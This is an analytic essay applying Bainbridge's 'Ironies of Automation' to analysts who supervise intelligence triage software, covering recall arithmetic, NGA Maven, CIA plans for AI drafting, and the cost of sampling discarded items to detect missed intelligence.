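# The Ironies of Automation in Supervising Intelligence Analysis Software

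## Intelligence triage software and the analysts who supervise it

Intelligence agencies collect far more images, intercepted messages and public documents than their staff can look at. Triage software sorts this material and determines which items people see. The analysts who use the software also partly supervise it, because they review what it passes to them and the agency relies on them to notice when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves people with its hardest tasks while removing the practice and attention those tasks need. How well her argument fits intelligence work depends on what the software does and what it leaves to the analyst.

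### What analysts do, and why they cannot read everything

Intelligence analysts interpret raw material for decision-makers such as presidents and military commanders. The material includes geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which covers satellite and drone imagery, maps and other location data; signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications; reports from human agents; and open-source intelligence, such as news, social media posts and commercial data. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, describes "sensemaking" as central to the work. Analysts look for patterns, form hypotheses, choose between competing interpretations and judge how much confidence a conclusion deserves. They also air disagreements before settling on a common view. To do any of this, they first have to see and read the relevant reports.

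Intelligence work is traditionally described as a cycle of collection, processing, analysis, production, and dissemination. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that Sherman Kent popularized this scheme just after the Second World War, when information was scarce and a small group of experts served a narrow set of readers. Information is no longer scarce. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and maps for the United States, had more than 290 petabytes (290 million gigabytes) in Amazon's cloud by May 2025, according to its director at the time in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the agency's data could triple over five to ten years as new government and commercial satellites come into full service. Budgets for analysts are unlikely to triple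 too. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* argues that the limit is what agencies can "prioritize, interpret, and act on in time to matter".

### How the software sorts

Triage software first converts an item, such as a satellite image or a recorded call, into a form it can process. It may transcribe and translate a call in a foreign language. It then scores how likely the item is to matter. MITRE's *The Prevailing Narratives About Open Source Intelligence Are Misguided* (2023) describes algorithms that could do this as soon as a piece of data arrives, checking its relevance "as defined by subject matter experts", its accuracy, and whether it needs special handling because it concerns an American. For imagery, the software uses computer vision models, which have learned from labelled pictures to recognise objects. Running such a model on new data is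 called inference, and Whitworth says that inference on newly collected images "yields detections". A detection identifies a shape as a ship or a vehicle, for example.

Triage software scores each item, and somebody has to choose a threshold. The software flags every item that scores above it and sends those items to an analyst. It discards the rest, which may stay in storage where a search could still find them, but it doesn't direct anyone to look. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that by the time he looks at an image, computer vision has already run and is "helping me to know which images to look at", as MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* quotes him. His own observations then go back into the AI systems as data. If analysts mostly look at the items the software flags, most of the data it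 gets back will be about those items.

In an invented example, 100,000 items reach an agency's triage software on an ordinary day, and 100 of them are important. The software flags 1,000 items, 90 of which are important.

| | Important | Unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Discarded | 10 | 98,990 | 99,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of important items that the software flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are important, here 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. The base rate is the share of all incoming items that are important, here 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. The ten important items the software missed are an assumption of this example. A real agency would have to estimate that number, which is difficult when nobody reads the discarded items.

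The 9% precision is mostly due to the low base rate of important items rather than to bad software. The software wrongly flags fewer than 1% of the unimportant items, but these outnumber the important ones by 999 to 1, so it produces 910 false flags and only 90 correct ones. If 1,000 of the day's items were important instead of 100, the same software, with the same recall and rate of false flags, would flag about 900 important items and about 900 unimportant ones, raising its precision to roughly 50%. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide to the software's quality. The software in the example sorts about 99.1% of items correctly, while a program that flagged nothing would sort 99.9% correctly.

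An agency can raise recall by lowering the threshold, but analysts then have more items to review, so the choice of threshold is partly a decision about staffing. Suppose a lower setting catches 95 of the 100 important items but flags 3,000 in all, which reduces precision to about 3%. An analyst who spends one minute on each item gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing the longer queue takes more than six analysts, compared with about two for the shorter one.

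### What agencies already use

The best-documented system is NGA Maven. It began in 2017, when the Pentagon had more drone video than its people could watch and created a task force to have machine learning make a first pass. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* dates its operational use to early 2018. NGA took over the geospatial part in January 2023. Maven's models pick out objects in images and video and direct analysts to what NGA calls "abnormal or significant activity". In May 2025 Whitworth said Maven had 20,000 active users, more than twice as many as in January. He also said that NGA was using AI to sift "the millions of detects we get a day", which suggests that there were by then too many detections for people to go through.

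Whitworth, the head of the agency that runs Maven, claimed that a team of 20 at the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and a related system, had matched and even exceeded the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. That is a claim about efficiency. He also reported that the delay in running the models had improved by 80% in a year. Neither figure measures Maven's recall or precision. NGA's web page lists models that "meet or exceed" human detection among the objectives that Maven has aided, but it gives no number.

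Some of the agency's output now skips the analyst. In 2025 Whitworth announced that a standard template marks such products "machine-generated GEOINT", so that a commander or the president knows that no human worked on them. A matrix on the template distinguishes machine interpretation of the image from machine distribution of the product. At the same event, Breaking Defense reported, he acknowledged that a human may still need to double-check in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. Software also processes some material before it reaches the agency. NGA's head of commercial operations put the share of contracts using some form of AI at "85 to 90 percent" under Luno, its programme for buying commercial analysis, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*. An NGA analyst may thus be reviewing material that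 a contractor's software has already sorted.

Public evidence on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, is thinner. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the NSA's Human Language Technology program automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, and analysts use it to triage millions of intercepts and read only the relevant fraction. This is a commentator's account with no agency document behind it, but it fits the pattern at NGA. The article's explanation for the pattern is that imagery, intercepts and open sources are rich in data and easy to measure, whereas the handling of secret agents and the harder parts of analysis are difficult to speed up.

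The CIA has said the most publicly about using AI for work beyond sorting. On 9 April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) describes his plan to put AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms over the next few years. They would draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's standards, and triage material and flag trends for people to review. Ellis said that within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

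Press accounts differ on how much people were involved in that first report. Defense One says only that the CIA used AI to generate it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was "written without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". None of the three identifies the report's subject or describes its quality, so the report is evidence of little beyond what the CIA is willing to try.

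### The case for automating

An agency without triage software also leaves most items unread, and it has no record of how it chose which ones to skip. In the example, the two analysts who can work through the flagged items could still read 960 items a day without the software. If they picked those at random from the 100,000, they would find about one of the 100 important items, whereas with the software they would see 90 for nearly the same effort. Real analysts would do better than chance because they know which sources and senders have been worth reading before, but the agency would need more than 200 of them to read everything.

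Automation can also reduce mistakes in routine work. NGA's Maritime Safety Office, which handles warnings to ships, categorises 1,100 automated messages a day with a system that, by Whitworth's account, cut data-entry errors by 35% and processing time by about 65%. Analysts can use the time saved for sensemaking, and NGA writes of machines that "liberate analysts to focus on critical projects". *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), another article in the CIA's journal, expects teams that combine computing power with human reasoning and judgment to respond more effectively, especially when conditions change quickly. It assumes that the people in these teams will maintain their judgment, which Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt.

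Failing to change also carries risks. In *Software-Defined Intelligence* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence), Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that technological change is raising the pressure on agencies to meet their customers' demands in new ways. He warns that without change the intelligence community may find itself "obsolete before it knows it". CIA director Ratcliffe drew a similar conclusion in June 2026. "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach," he said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), because no such approach exists. He said the agency would take "smart risks" and "course correct as we go".

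This is a serious case, and the arithmetic about unread items seems almost impossible to rebut at present volumes. It settles whether to use triage software, but not how many people should supervise it or what skills they need to keep. Ratcliffe's promise to correct course also depends on someone noticing that the course is wrong.

### Three jobs for a supervising analyst

A supervising analyst's job is to review the software's output and notice when it goes wrong. This involves three kinds of work that differ a good deal in difficulty.

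One of the analyst's jobs is to judge flagged items. In the example, she opens 1,000 items, keeps 90 and rejects 910, or about ten for each one she keeps. She can err by forwarding something worthless or dismissing something that mattered, but in both cases the item is on her screen and she can check it against other sources. As software takes up drafting, she also has to judge whether the material cited in a draft supports the sentence and whether the stated confidence is right. According to The Cipher Brief, CIA analysts are now working out in practice how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to attach to it.

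Finding important items among the discards is a different task, because nothing on the screen prompts the analyst to look. In the example, ten of the 99,000 discards are important, or one in 9,900, so an analyst who spent a minute on each would go about four working weeks between finds. The missed items are also unlikely to be random. If the software scores relevance by a definition that experts wrote beforehand, as MITRE describes, it may give a low score to a new kind of weapon or an unfamiliar group because nobody had thought to define it. Such a definition helps least with "searching for unknown behaviors at unknown locations", which NGA wants ASPEN, its new system for producing intelligence, to support.

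The analyst's remaining job is to notice when the software itself has gone wrong, which no single item can show. Some failures are obvious. On 17 November 2026 the NSA's internal classified network went down, and the agency asked non-emergency staff to stagger their arrival, according to the press reports gathered in Kiss 104 FM's *NSA internal communication system down* (2026). The NSA attributed the outage to "scheduled routine maintenance". But triage software can fail while appearing to run normally. Suppose the people under surveillance change their slang, and recall in the example drops from 90% to 60%. The software may still flag 1,000 items a day, but with 60 important ones among them instead of 90. The analyst would see the same result on a quiet day when recall was still 90% but only 67 important items came in.

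An opponent might also cause such a failure on purpose. Later that November, news broke that hackers had breached an unclassified system that the CIA, NGA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use for open-source analysis. WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) describes exposed information but no disruption to critical capabilities, and reports no tampering with data or scores. Still, open-source work requires a connection to outside networks, and an intruder who altered the software's inputs could lower its recall without stopping it.

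Once somebody notices the fault, the agency may have to switch the software off until engineers repair it. People must then do the software's work, a change known as the take-over. In the example, a staff of two would have to handle 100,000 items a day.

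## Bainbridge's argument, premise by premise

Two analysts facing 100,000 items are an extreme case of a problem that control engineers were already discussing in the early 1980s. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) began as a paper for a 1982 conference on human-machine systems in Baden-Baden, and was published the next year as a "Brief Paper" in *Automatica*, a control engineering journal. It draws on other researchers' studies of plant operators, pilots and people watching displays, and on her own knowledge of working plants, but reports no experiment of her own. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, reports that Google Scholar listed 1,800 scholarly works citing it by November 2016. Strauch, who had investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared several of them with her predictions.

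Bainbridge writes mainly about process control, which means keeping temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets in plants such as refineries and power stations. In the plants she has in mind, a computer does this under normal conditions and an operator takes over under abnormal ones. She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, credit her with a harsher definition, a solution that makes a problem bigger. Their version echoes her abstract, where she writes that automation "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". But her paper does not rule out that a plant could have more trouble with its operators and still run better overall.

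### Designers automate what they can specify

Bainbridge starts with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove him. But designers also make mistakes, and she says these can be a major source of operating problems, though she admits that people who have data on this are reluctant to publish it. A designer who tries to remove the operator also still leaves him "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are left over rather than chosen because people are good at them, so they may be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

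For a control engineer in 1983, automating a task generally meant writing rules for it. Machine learning needs labelled examples instead. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, notes that machine learning is excellent when it has many past situations to learn from and far less capable in novel ones. So the work left to intelligence analysts is less arbitrary than the work left to plant operators. It tends to involve subjects with few precedents, such as a weapon nobody has photographed before, and these are often what an agency most wants to understand.

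Designers may also fail to automate a task because they don't know that anyone does it. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as imagined from work as done, and argue that the two always differ. An analyst reading a military unit's messages for one purpose might notice that the unit has gone quiet. Software that scores each message as it arrives has nothing to score when a unit stops sending. Unless somebody specified silence as a signal, nobody checks for it once the analyst stops reading.

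People also stay in automated systems for reasons unrelated to what the software can do. Bainbridge expected the public to reject high-risk systems with no human in them, and Whitworth similarly allowed that a human may still need to double-check products for targeting and warning.

### Take-over comes at a bad moment

The operator now has to monitor the automation and, when it fails, take over or at least call someone more experienced who can. Bainbridge discusses taking over first. Experienced operators move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, whereas a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has been watching a computer do the job "may now be an inexperienced one". If he takes over, he may cause swings too, and he will find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his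 last correction. Something has probably also gone wrong with the process, or he would not have been needed, so he has to take unusual actions. He therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than an average operator, but he is likely to have neither.

Strauch describes almost exactly this happening on a cruise ship. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. They raised the system's steering limit to silence an alarm and handed the watch to the second mate, who knew nothing of these settings. As the turns grew, he switched to manual steering, the standard advice when automation behaves strangely, and made the turns worse. The ship heeled over to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

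Most of Bainbridge's argument about manual control doesn't carry over to intelligence work. Reading a report takes no physical timing, and an analyst's misjudgment doesn't make later messages more erratic, as a badly timed correction can do to a physical process. The case for applying her argument to analysts therefore has to rest mainly on what she says about cognitive skill.

Whether analysts take over at a bad moment depends on why the software stopped. If a server failed, the messages are no harder to judge than before. If recall dropped because the people under surveillance changed their slang, analysts take over when the messages have become harder to read. An opponent who sabotages the software can also choose when they have to take over. The workload rises whatever the cause. A plant operator who takes over still has one plant to run, but the two analysts inherit more messages than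 people could read, and much of their skill would have to go into choosing which to leave unread. Bainbridge's simplest remedy, an automatic shut-down where that is easy and cheap, only partly helps them, because they can stop the software without physical danger but can't stop the messages from arriving.

A larger difference is the time available to respond. Bainbridge argues that only a reliable automatic response is any use when a process can get out of hand within seconds, but that an operator has a chance to work out what is happening when there are several minutes. In her conclusion she grants that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". An analyst writing a long assessment of a country's missile programme may have weeks, and could lose the software for a day without much harm. The take-over premise is therefore weak for that sort of work, but it still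 holds for attack warnings and targeting, where minutes can count.

Even so, having hours doesn't guarantee a good take-over. Strauch describes a pipeline that burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms went off almost at once in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, but the operators attributed them to a column separation, a break in the flow that can form where a pipeline rises and falls with the terrain. They ran the pumps twice to close the supposed gap, which forced more oil out through the rupture. The supervisors they called in agreed with the diagnosis. The operators had time to think, but they kept their first explanation for more than 17 hours, until evidence came from outside the control room, when a company employee at the site told them what had happened. More than 800,000 gallons of oil spilled. An analyst with a week to spare may be no better placed if everything she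 can consult has passed through the same faulty software.

### Knowledge lasts through use and feedback

Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve this knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and gives the example of a school subject that her readers once passed an exam in and have ignored since. She also argues that people acquire it only by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practice leaves them with facts they neither understand well nor remember. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant's state, which takes time to build. She mentions a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later operators would not have.

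Feedback is scarcer in intelligence work than in a control room. Bainbridge notes that operators under manual control often learn the results of their actions within a few seconds, soon enough to correct their own errors. An analyst who dismisses an intercepted message as chatter may never find out that it mattered, and if the software discards the message, no analyst will remember it.

If expertise grows only with feedback, then analysts who read everything themselves probably never became as skilled as a good operator, and they have less skill to lose to automation. But the reading did teach them what ordinary traffic from a given place looks like, which takes repetition more than feedback. Analysts who see only 1,000 flagged items out of 100,000 lose most of that repetition. So the claim about use fits triage better than the claim about feedback.

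### Watching for rare faults, and checking better decisions

Bainbridge thinks these problems remain even if the operator only watches and calls a supervisor when something looks wrong. The supervisor's knowledge also fades if he doesn't use it. She cites Mackworth's vigilance experiments for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to monitor the source, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log is the classic way to hold their attention, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

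How well this fits analysts depends on what they are watching. The queue at the invented agency is hardly a source on which nothing happens, since one flagged item in eleven is important. The discarded items and the condition of the software are much closer to such a source. Bainbridge also warns that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, and she wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Triage software similarly hides a fall in recall if its queue stays full.

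Her remaining point about monitoring would hold even for an operator whose attention never lapsed. Owners install a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time whether it is applying its rules correctly. The operator can only judge at "some meta-level" whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch et al., 2024) cites a study of stock exchange traders who moved from executing trades to monitoring them. The traders could not keep up in real time, so they watched at a higher level of abstraction, and they missed still more trades while making sense of that information.

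The argument conflates two advantages a computer may have, speed and better judgment. Agencies adopted triage software mainly for speed. An analyst may well judge a single satellite image better than the software does, even though she could never judge 100,000. In that case she can check a sample of its decisions at her own pace, so supervision is incomplete but not impossible. The argument fully applies only where the software also judges each item better than she would, which may be becoming more common. In the preprint *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review evidence that AI systems passed human expert baselines between 2023 and 2026 on a growing set of bounded, well-specified tasks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. They discount some of these results because companies graded their own models or because test material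 had leaked into training data, and none of the tasks they list is intelligence triage.

### A job only for someone already in control

Bainbridge derives what she calls a paradox from these premises. Automation gives the operator a task that "is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is running the process at the time. To notice a fault or take over, he must know how the process should behave, which he learns by controlling it regularly, and what it is doing now, which he learns by controlling it that day. Automation stops him from controlling it, so his job no longer gives him the knowledge he needs. She defines a paradox as a statement that seems absurd "though perhaps really well-founded", so she is not alleging a logical contradiction.

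The weakest point in the argument is the word "only". If people can get some of this knowledge in other ways, the operator's task becomes difficult rather than impossible. Bainbridge evidently thinks they can, because she suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, a simulator. She adds that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Some experimental evidence supports the weaker conclusion. Wickens and Kessel, whom Strauch cites, found that operators detected system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring automation.

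Bainbridge calls it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". Operators who handle alarms all day get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it as part of their normal work, but they get almost none when the automation rarely needs them. The better triage software performs, the harder it is to justify paying analysts to practise without it.

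Even if better automation leaves analysts less prepared to take over when it fails, it may still do less harm overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that triage software fails twelve times a year and analysts miss one important warning each time. An improved version fails once a year, but by then the analysts are out of practice and miss three warnings. The agency now misses three warnings a year instead of twelve, even though the take-over goes worse. Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. Strauch, who thinks the ironies remain unresolved, reports that two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States when the 1983 paper appeared, whereas the two most recent fatal ones before he wrote were in 2009 and 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. In intelligence, fewer missed warnings may not mean less harm, since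 one missed warning of an attack can outweigh years of good sorting.

### Does automation free analysts for harder work?

Much of the case for triage software rests on the hope that analysts will spend the time they save on harder problems. Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, expressed this hope during a panel discussion on AI, which Lopez reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*. She divided analysts' time by whether they already knew the location and whether they already knew the activity. They spent as much as half of it on familiar activity in places where everybody was already looking, and less than ten percent on unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places, which she called "the discovery piece". She wanted machines to handle chores such as detecting changes and identifying objects, so that people could work on questions like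 when and how Russia might go into central Europe.

If software took over the entire familiar half of analysts' work and they gave all the saved time to discovery, discovery would rise from about 10% of their time to about 60%. If they needed half of the saved time to check the software's work, discovery would still reach 35%.

Bainbridge replies that by removing the easy parts of a job, automation "can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult". She doesn't explain how at that point, but her premises suggest it is because routine work supplies practice and a sense of what is normal. Someone who has looked at the same airfield for years knows when a vehicle is out of place there, and probably draws on that knowledge when examining an airfield that nobody has studied.

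The experiments she cites had mixed results. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots reported more planning under autopilot during aircraft emergencies, apparently because they no longer had to steer, which is the effect Kalweit hoped for. But in abnormal environmental conditions they reported planning in less depth, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with the conditions. In a study by Ephrath, operators performed worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

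Later research does not support the hope either. Simkute and colleagues describe an experiment that gave air traffic controllers an aid for detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft. The aid should have left them with capacity for more complex tasks, but it did not reduce their workload in other demanding tasks, such as communicating and handing aircraft over. Either it saved them too little effort or they could not redirect the effort it saved. The same review covers an early study of Copilot, a programming assistant. Programmers with Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they succeeded, partly because they had to work out whether the generated code was correct. Coding assistants have improved greatly since then, so the size of that effect is out of date, but the need to check remains wherever an error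 would be serious.

The hope is widespread. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, read more than 120 articles by people who design apps and websites, along with 62 Reddit threads. Many of these designers expected AI to leave them more time for strategic and creative work, while one complained that checking its output used up the time saved. These opinions don't establish whether AI frees up that time. For intelligence analysts, the outcome probably depends a good deal on managers. If managers respond to faster sorting by sending each analyst a longer queue, discovery will stay at ten percent.

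Kalweit's analysts welcomed help with mundane work, but she expected friction if a machine began interpreting activity for them, which is the work they value most. Bainbridge saw a similar attachment to skill among plant operators. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Without skill, she wrote, the job is "very boring but very responsible", and offers no chance to acquire the qualities that the responsibility demands. The CIA's plan to have AI draft key judgments goes well beyond the point at which Kalweit expected friction.

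### What later authors kept and changed

Later authors have mostly accepted the premises and added cases. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) examined case studies from three fields that depend heavily on technology. They concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained, and acknowledged that published cases cannot establish how widespread the problems are. The same caution applies to the accidents Strauch discusses and to the 26 automation-related airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 that Endsley mentions, because nobody has a matching count of the faults that crews caught in time.

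One irony that Strauch adds is that automation can hide weaknesses a person already had. The captain of a turboprop that crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed his first attempts at the examinations for first officer and for captain, and had trouble with instrument approaches both times. He usually let the autopilot fly these approaches. On the night of the accident the autopilot held the correct flight path, but the aircraft had no automatic speed control, and he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. A well-filtered queue could likewise keep an agency from learning that an analyst is poor at finding important items in raw traffic.

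He also found that people keep making errors that their whole industry knows about. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, airline crews failed to monitor their airspeed because they believed the automatic throttle was controlling it. Governments investigate such crashes, and pilots, airlines and regulators read the reports. Intelligence agencies keep many of their failures secret, so they are less able to learn from each other's mistakes.

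Endsley asks what changes when the automation is AI. She turns the final irony into a general rule, the "automation conundrum", which holds that as a system's automation becomes more extensive and reliable, people become less aware of critical information and less able to take over. Most of her new ironies are about understanding the software. Machine-learning software has no written rules to read, as a plant's control program did. Even its developers may not know which features of a situation it relies on, and its behaviour can change after its users have got used to it. People also tend to anchor on its recommendation and then look for evidence that agrees. When it writes fluent prose, they lose cues they would normally use to judge how far to trust a claim, such as its source. That is a bigger problem for drafted reports than for triage, because an analyst who opens a flagged image can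 still examine the image itself.

In another of the new ironies, Endsley wrote in 2023 that AI "is still not that intelligent", citing ChatGPT's fabrications and machine learning's trouble with unfamiliar situations. The expert-level results that Margondai and colleagues review make this hard to maintain as a general statement, although in July 2026 they still saw people ahead, by a shrinking margin, on genuinely novel problems and on long tasks that demand high reliability. Bainbridge's 1983 argument applies even when automation is good, because better software makes decisions that are harder to check and leaves its supervisors with less practice. The argument would fail only if the software became good enough to need no supervision.

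Generative AI also makes the argument apply to slow work, which Bainbridge's concession about time pressure had seemed to exclude. Simkute and colleagues describe a shift from production to evaluation, in which people review what they used to write. In the studies they cite, programmers said they understood generated code less well than their own and had trouble spotting its errors. Margondai and colleagues find clear evidence of a move towards verification and oversight in experiments, but so far very little in labour-market data. An analyst may have all afternoon to review a drafted assessment, but she will spend part of that time learning what she would already have known had she weighed the sources and written it herself.

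## What a supervising analyst can and cannot check

An analyst reviewing a drafted assessment can read all of it, though she may understand it less well than one she wrote herself. When she supervises triage software, however, she sees only the items it flags. She can measure its precision by counting how many of those items matter, but she cannot measure its recall because nobody reads the discarded items to find out how many were important.

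### A fault can look like a quiet day

When recall falls, the analyst receives fewer important items, just as on a quiet day. The table compares a quiet day with a fall in recall from 90% to 70% in the running example.

| | Ordinary day | Software fault | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important items arriving | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Important items flagged | 90 | 70 | 70 |
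| All items flagged | 1,000 | 980 | 980 |
| Important items missed | 10 | 30 | 8 |

The analyst can see only the two rows of flagged items, which are identical for the fault and the quiet day. Precision is about 7% in both cases, so it doesn't help her tell them apart. If the drop coincides with a holiday or a ceasefire, she has a ready explanation for it.

Graceful degradation means getting worse gradually instead of collapsing. Engineers had listed it among the advantages of people over machines, but Bainbridge warned against copying it in computers because it makes failures harder to monitor. She wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously." Triage software tends to degrade gradually, since it gives a message in unfamiliar slang a low score, as it does idle chatter.

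Bainbridge proposed that the automatic system watch for unusual movements in the process as well as control it. An agency could track how many messages contain words new to the software, or how the distribution of scores changes from day to day. That might catch a broad change, such as a whole group switching to another language. But the fall to 70% recall involves only 20 extra misses among 100,000 items, and a change in 0.02% of the traffic could easily be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

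### What it costs to read the discards

An analyst can look for missed items directly by reading a random sample of the discards. The 99,000 discards include ten important items. If she reads a fraction *f* of the discards, her chance of missing all ten is about (1 − *f*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 26%. She therefore has to read about 25,600 discards for a 95% chance of finding at least one important item. At a minute each, that takes 427 hours, compared with 17 hours for the flagged queue.

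Lawyers have a similar problem when software sorts a company's documents for a lawsuit. They call the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin is far too wide for the agency, because two percent of its discards is 1,980 items. A sample of 2,399 would contain none of the ten missed items about 78% of the time. A sample with no important items is consistent with perfect recall, but also with about 120 misses and a recall of 42%.

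Small samples work better in lawsuits because relevant documents are usually more common there. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in this kind of review, gives an example. A team samples 1,078 discarded documents and finds three relevant ones, so the discard pile could hold between 60 and 810 relevant documents. Recall is still between 83% and 99%, which implies that the team had already found about 4,000 relevant documents. For an agency that has found 90, the same range of misses would put recall between 10% and 60%.

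Pooling samples over weeks spreads out the reading but doesn't reduce the total. One analyst who reads 480 random discards every working day has a 95% chance of finding at least one missed item after about 62 days, by which time she has read nearly 30,000. The agency needs one analyst for this instead of the 53 it would take to read 25,600 items in a day, but it waits three months for the result. She can also detect a lasting fall in recall from the pooled sample, though she will probably find nothing unusual if the fault lasts only a week. In 62 days she should find about three missed items if recall is 90%, and about nine if it is 70%. If the agency investigates whenever she finds seven or more, it will catch the fall about four times in five, with a false alarm about one time in thirty.

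Targeting the sample saves far more time. Suppose that five of the ten missed items are among the 5,000 discards with the highest scores, the ones the software almost flagged. The analyst then has a 95% chance of finding at least one if she reads about 2,250 of these, which takes 38 hours instead of 427. But she has no chance of finding the other five, which may be the ones the agency most needs to know about. *What AI Can and Cannot Do for the Intelligence Community* (Defense One, 2021) gives the example of a model trained only on pictures of airliners. It cannot classify a MiG-29 fighter, and there is no reason to expect the fighter to score just below the threshold.

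An agency can combine the two approaches if every discard has a known chance of selection. Each important item found in the sample is then weighted by the number of discards it represents. Li and Kanoulas (2020) developed a method of this general kind in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*. It adapts where it samples and still gives an unbiased estimate of the number of relevant documents left unread. Suppose the analyst divides her 480 items a day into 200 from the 5,000 near misses and 280 from the other 94,000 discards. She will find an important item among the near misses about once a week, but one among the other discards only about once in three months. Each of those rarer finds counts as 336 misses, so the estimate for any short period will vary widely.

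### Options that never reach judgment

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) is named for a failure in which software has already filtered out every possible target but one, so the commander can only approve or reject the one on the screen. Being sceptical of that target won't tell him what the others were. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports special operations, argues that the usual warnings about trusting software too much don't address this failure. They concern automation bias, in which a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to require systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets and their own uncertainty, even when this takes more time.

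Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's software was monitoring a hotel's cameras when an opponent left by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches elsewhere. Later, another sensor suggested that the man had left the building, and an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert presents this as an illustration rather than proof. The analyst could catch the software's miss because the team still had the footage and something other than the software's ranking had prompted a search.

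When an attack or a missile test becomes known, analysts at intelligence agencies could do something similar by searching the stored discards for messages that pointed to it. This could turn up messages that the software scored very low, which a sample of near misses would not include. It works only for events an agency eventually hears about, and it comes too late to warn of them.

Talbert's distinction seems right, but it also applies to human staffs, who drop options before a commander sees them. An agency without triage software also leaves most of its items unread. His argument is therefore a better guide to how software should present its results than to whether an agency should use it. His remedy is also limited, because software that displays its second-best target still can't display an alternative it never identified as a target.

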